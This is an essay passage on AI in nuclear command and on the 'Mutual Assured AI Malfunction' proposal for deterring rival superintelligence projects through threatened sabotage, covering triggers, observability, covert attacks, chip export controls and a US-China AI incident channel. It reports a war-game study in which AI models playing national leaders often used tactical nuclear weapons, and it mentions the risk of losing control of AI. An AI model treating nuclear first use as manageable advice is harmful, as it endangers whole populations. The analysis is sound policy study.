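The best candidate for a simple "none" rule about AI is that no machine should decide to use a nuclear weapon. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says that the two leaders, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that the official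 Chinese summary echoed the point. The leaders stated a principle but made no provision for checking compliance.

The principle has support beyond those two leaders. Under American law, the use of AI must not compromise the principle of keeping a human in the loop when the country employs nuclear weapons. India endorsed the principle in October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Yet National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China's pledge on human control* reports that two Democrats in Congress, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, wrote to President Trump that September asking him to get Xi to commit to it. Xi had endorsed the principle less than two years earlier, so they evidently did not think a sentence in a summary was enough.

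The nuclear powers have been much less willing to accept anything broader. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, the United Nations reported. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained. The resolution also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

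The difference between the launch decision and the systems around it matters because AI is likely to enter those systems first. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* expects this to happen over the next decade, with AI also playing a larger role in supporting decisions. Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* supports these uses, provided that humans keep the choice to launch. It quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep it subordinate to people. A rule that humans must make the launch decision leaves open how much AI may do beforehand. A president could have six minutes to decide, with a warning compiled by one AI system and a recommendation from another, and still satisfy the rule.

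*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study from King's College London, gives some reason to worry about advice from AI in a crisis. In its simulated crises, AI models played the leaders of nuclear powers, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) in 95 per cent of the games. The models stopped short of general nuclear war when the game had no time limit, but crossed that line under deadlines. The study suggests that they may have learned from Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable, or may lack the fear that restrains people. A game can't reproduce a real crisis, and no country has given a model authority over nuclear weapons. Still, a leader who trusted such a model might receive advice that treats the first nuclear use, the clearest line there is, as a manageable step.

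Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first rule covers far more than the second, since most military decisions are minor. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Neither government has explained how the understanding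 would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

That same day the two presidents and Vladimir Putin did put another principle in writing, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because otherwise both countries could use the phrase for different degrees of autonomy.

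A wider rule about autonomous weapons has made less progress. Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, a UN conference on weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human oversight ended with a promise of more talks within two years. About 100 countries wanted regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. According to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), activists say that in a few places armies have already used drones that can strike on their own. States that expect an advantage from such weapons have a reason to refuse a ban, while leaders have little to gain from letting a computer launch their missiles.

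That self-interest is the best reason to expect human control over nuclear launches to last, whereas the median line in the Taiwan Strait offered China nothing. But the rule mainly governs what each state does with its own arsenal, so a state could obey it while its agents read a rival's files or damaged the rival's power grid. It is also the hardest line to verify, since a missile looks the same in flight whether a person or a machine decided to launch it. Human control would probably weaken gradually, as warning times shortened and officers grew used to accepting the machine's advice, and neither Washington nor Beijing could easily see this happening on the other side.

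## Could rivals hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage?

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments could threaten sabotage to limit how capable a rival's AI becomes. A promise to keep humans in charge of missiles sets no such limit. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a data company, at the time. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It defines superintelligence as AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental work.

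They argue that a state that had superintelligence to itself could invent weapons faster than anyone else and might even find a way to disarm its nuclear rivals, while a state that lost control of it would endanger everybody. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, and no promise of peaceful use would reassure them. Rivals would also have the means to interfere. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the leading projects need data centres too big and hot to bury easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Rivals would therefore sabotage a project they feared, covertly at first and then, if that failed, through open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on things unrelated to AI. Because every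 government expects this, none makes a bid for dominance.

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that this already describes the superpowers' situation. The proponents' summary in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, says more cautiously that we "may soon enter" such a relationship. The cautious version is easier to defend. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, asks why nobody has yet observed any threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Governments could have kept any threats or sabotage secret. But the lax security that Hendrycks and Khoja describe also counts against the stronger claim, because companies that expected a foreign power to wreck their work would presumably guard it better.

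MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear rivals are fairly safe because neither can destroy all the other's missiles in a first strike. MAIM relies on the threat of a first strike, which works only if the rival's project stays vulnerable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says this inverts the logic that kept the peace in the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But China could attack American data centres, whereas Iran could not do the same to American nuclear plants. The closer precedent is China's own nuclear programme, which American officials considered attacking before its first test in 1964 but decided to leave alone.

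### What would set off an attack?

Hendrycks's preferred trigger is fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without people. An appendix to the 2025 paper also lists highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology as worrying abilities. When an interviewer for Lawfare, an American national security publication, suggested that superintelligence in either field would be enough to trigger the strategy, Hendrycks answered that it would depend.

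MIRI sets out seven conditions for deterrence to succeed. A rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line, and that line must be easy to monitor and to communicate. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must be weighing costs and benefits. MIRI thinks MAIM fails mainly on the conditions about the red line. Training a model to program well also makes it better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. Its abilities can also grow after training in ways its developers don't foresee, so a foreign intelligence service would struggle to judge them from a distance.

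Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar case in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or Washington might miss a new algorithm that needed few chips. Arnold gives the example of R1, which surprised American policymakers in January 2025 because DeepSeek had built it with much less infrastructure than its American competitors. He also notes that a country can use the same spying to monitor a rival or to steal its methods, and the rival can't tell which.

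MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering huge amounts of computing power in data centres.

| Proposed trigger | What a rival could see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Little, without spies or inspectors | It comes very late |
| Great skill at cyberattack or virology | What the model does in tests or in use | The same skills help defenders and doctors |
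| Concentrated computing power | Large buildings, heat and electricity use | Better algorithms need less of it |
| Making advanced chips | A small number of factories | It would hold back useful AI as well |

Triggers that are easier to see are further from the danger. A threat to bomb a country for building a data centre has the same weakness as a threat to go to war over a survey ship. A trigger based on chips has a further problem, because most of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan.

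Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. Laws also constrain people despite using vague words like "reasonable". Both examples support the argument less than they seem to. The American warning may have prevented a blackout, but it didn't stop the Volt Typhoon hackers from establishing themselves in water and energy networks. "Reasonable" works in law because a judge eventually decides what it meant, and nobody could do that for Washington and Beijing.

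Proponents of deterrence by sabotage also expect rivals to clarify their limits through constant talks, chip location checks and inspections of data centres. MIRI calls this reasoning circular, since a state would need the threat of sabotage to win inspections and would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A government could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres, but that would look much more like blackmail.

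### A project in six steps

In an invented example, a project would take people ten more years of research without AI. AI does a share s of that research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, so the work runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Every four months, a new model takes over another tenth of the work.

| Model | Months since the first | Share automated | Research speed | Time left at that speed |
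|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 2× | 5 years |
| 2 | 4 | 60% | 2.5× | 3 years 9 months |
| 3 | 8 | 70% | 3.3× | 2 years 7 months |
| 4 | 12 | 80% | 5× | 18 months |
| 5 | 16 | 90% | 10× | 7 months |
| 6 | 20 | 100% | Limited only by computers | Unknown |

Each model adds the same tenth. When the second appears, the danger seems almost four years away, and few leaders would start a crisis over it when they could wait for the third. In the earlier calculation with small steps, the defender gave up because it had less and less left to protect. Here the rival has more at stake with each step and should become more willing to act, but it runs out of time. If its intelligence is eight months old, then on the day the sixth model arrives and the project first crosses the line of full automation, the rival is just learning about the fourth model, when there still seemed to be 18 months left.

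Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months to years between full automation and superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to respond. Whether that is enough depends on how old the rival's information is and how long the rival needs to prepare an attack. With the eight-month delay in this example, a six-month transition would end before anyone outside knew it had started.

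The last rows depend on the assumption that only human labour slows research. Mazarr doubts this and expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields, with years needed to test discoveries and manufacture anything from them. On his view, the rival would have much longer to react, but no model would stand out as the one to attack.

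If he is right, a decisive lead is also less likely. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could gain one, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* sets out the proposal's reasoning before rejecting it. In the table, a one-model lead makes the leader's research a quarter faster at the start, but twice as fast when the fifth model appears. So the small gap is reassuring only as long as research doesn't speed up this sharply.

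### Does a delay deter anyone?

Even if the rival noticed in time, sabotage might only slow the project. MIRI points out that developers monitor a model's performance closely during training and can go back to the last good copy if someone tampers with it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably hit only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many sites with different owners, who could switch them off once an attack began. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

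In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within weeks of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a government loses its AI programme whether it stops the programme itself or a rival destroys it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 100 to a government, trying costs 5, and sabotage works with probability s. The government expects 100(1 − s) − 5 if it tries and nothing if it stops, so stopping is better only if sabotage works more than 95 per cent of the time. If the rival would also do 50 of damage to other things, such as the power grid, whether or not the sabotage worked, stopping is better if sabotage works more than 45 per cent of the time. That is why MIRI expects the threat to shift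 from spoiling the project towards punishing the country, which is much more dangerous.

The objection leaves out one benefit of stopping. Under MAIM the rival is supposed to stop too, which is why *Against racing to AGI* describes mutual deterrence as a reciprocal slowdown. If the end of the rival's programme is worth 40, stopping is better whenever sabotage works more than 55 per cent of the time, even without extra punishment. But each government would have to believe that the other had stopped.

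Some research suggests that leaders might value mutual restraint highly. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* uses game theory to conclude that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, since it would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of damage to liberal democracy. Leaders who believed this would mainly need assurance that the other side wasn't cheating, and would be much easier to deter with the threat of sabotage.

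Hendrycks and Khoja also argue, more plausibly, that MAIM would be useful even if it failed to deter a state determined to race. Threats tied to the riskiest methods could push that state towards safer ones, and protecting its project would use up money and staff.

### Would the sabotage stay covert and limited?

Evidence from games suggests that they might. In two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, according to MIRI. Both projects slowed but continued, and MIRI's writer had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even strikes stopped AI development. MIRI calls the sample limited. The results also partly reflect what the organisers already believed, because a game's rules or umpires decide how much damage sabotage does.

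This pattern resembles Schram's hassling, which in his model can embolden the target state. If Beijing believed Washington would rely on hackers, it might gamble on a bigger AI project.

Covert sabotage may fail to deter because it can look like an ordinary fault. A government that blames a software bug for a ruined training run learns nothing about its rival's limits. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a state that expects disruption will be deterred whoever causes it. But a state that recognises sabotage will want to know who did it and may well retaliate. The aftermath of Stuxnet was mild. Some analysts saw attacks on US banks that began in 2011 as a reply, and American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over them. The attacks flooded websites with traffic and didn't lead to war, but Iran was far weaker than the United States, and it went on enriching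 uranium.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a standoff based on threats of sabotage may arise by default. It would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it, and both conditions may weaken as projects improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, the only threat left would be missile strikes. Russia faced a similar choice in Ukraine, and it invaded after its limited campaign had become less rewarding.

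Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want governments to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. If a state protected its projects that way and refused to negotiate, they would conclude that its intentions were hostile. But AI companies have to keep out ordinary thieves as well as foreign saboteurs, and the same security measures work against both. A company that was only protecting its customers and designs could therefore alarm a foreign government.

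Arnold describes how such alarm could escalate. If each side believes the other will attack once it thinks a breakthrough is close, each has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, because governments would fear a sudden breakthrough under any doctrine. But a declared policy of attacking first also gives them reason to fear an attack.

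Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would harden and disperse them so that nobody could gain by striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise recommends a more resilient AI industry and defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of progress. But Mazarr also wants the best possible intelligence about Chinese AI, and Washington would know less about China's projects if China hid and dispersed them too.

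If progress is as gradual as he expects, his approach seems safer, because no single step would justify a war and a standing threat to start one would add risk for little gain. MAIM makes the most sense if progress is sudden, but then rivals would have to attack at a moment they are likely to miss.

### Chip controls and a hotline

Washington has openly tried to slow Chinese AI mainly through export controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened them to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and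 threatened countermeasures. Beijing could also apply pressure with its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had suspended only until later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

Each of these measures is too small to start a war over, and together they could hold a rival back for years. But they aren't the threat that MAIM describes, because Washington did not tell Beijing that it would restrict chips if a Chinese company crossed some line in AI research, and it has not said what China could do to get the restrictions lifted. Their timing seems to depend partly on diplomacy. Trump had delayed tougher limits, and told reporters that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". That week he also suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go on sale in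 China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He seems to want to keep China a few years behind the leading edge as it advances.

The two governments have also agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed both the next day in almost the same words, but wrote "AI" throughout (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Super intelligence is Trump's name for AI in general, so the American wording doesn't limit the agreement to more advanced systems. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on the term. Neither government's quoted passage defines an incident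 or specifies what either country must do after one.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the dialogue should help the two countries prevent misunderstandings, share good methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and alert each other directly to serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). He added that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

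The Shenzhen meeting ended with promises of more cooperation on AI and an agreement to draw up a plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. The understanding that Bessent reported, on human involvement in military decisions, covers how armies use AI but does not limit what governments and companies can build. In a speech at the same summit, Trump admitted that AI had some bad elements and needed care. But he rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain it (Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*), as a threshold for AI development would.

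So the two countries have a channel for talking but no agreed limit on AI projects. Like the military hotline that Jiang proposed, the channel could still carry warnings about stray AI agents. It is much less suited to dealing with sabotage, because a government that had secretly ruined a rival's training run would be unlikely to admit it. If the rival asked, it would have little reason to believe a denial.
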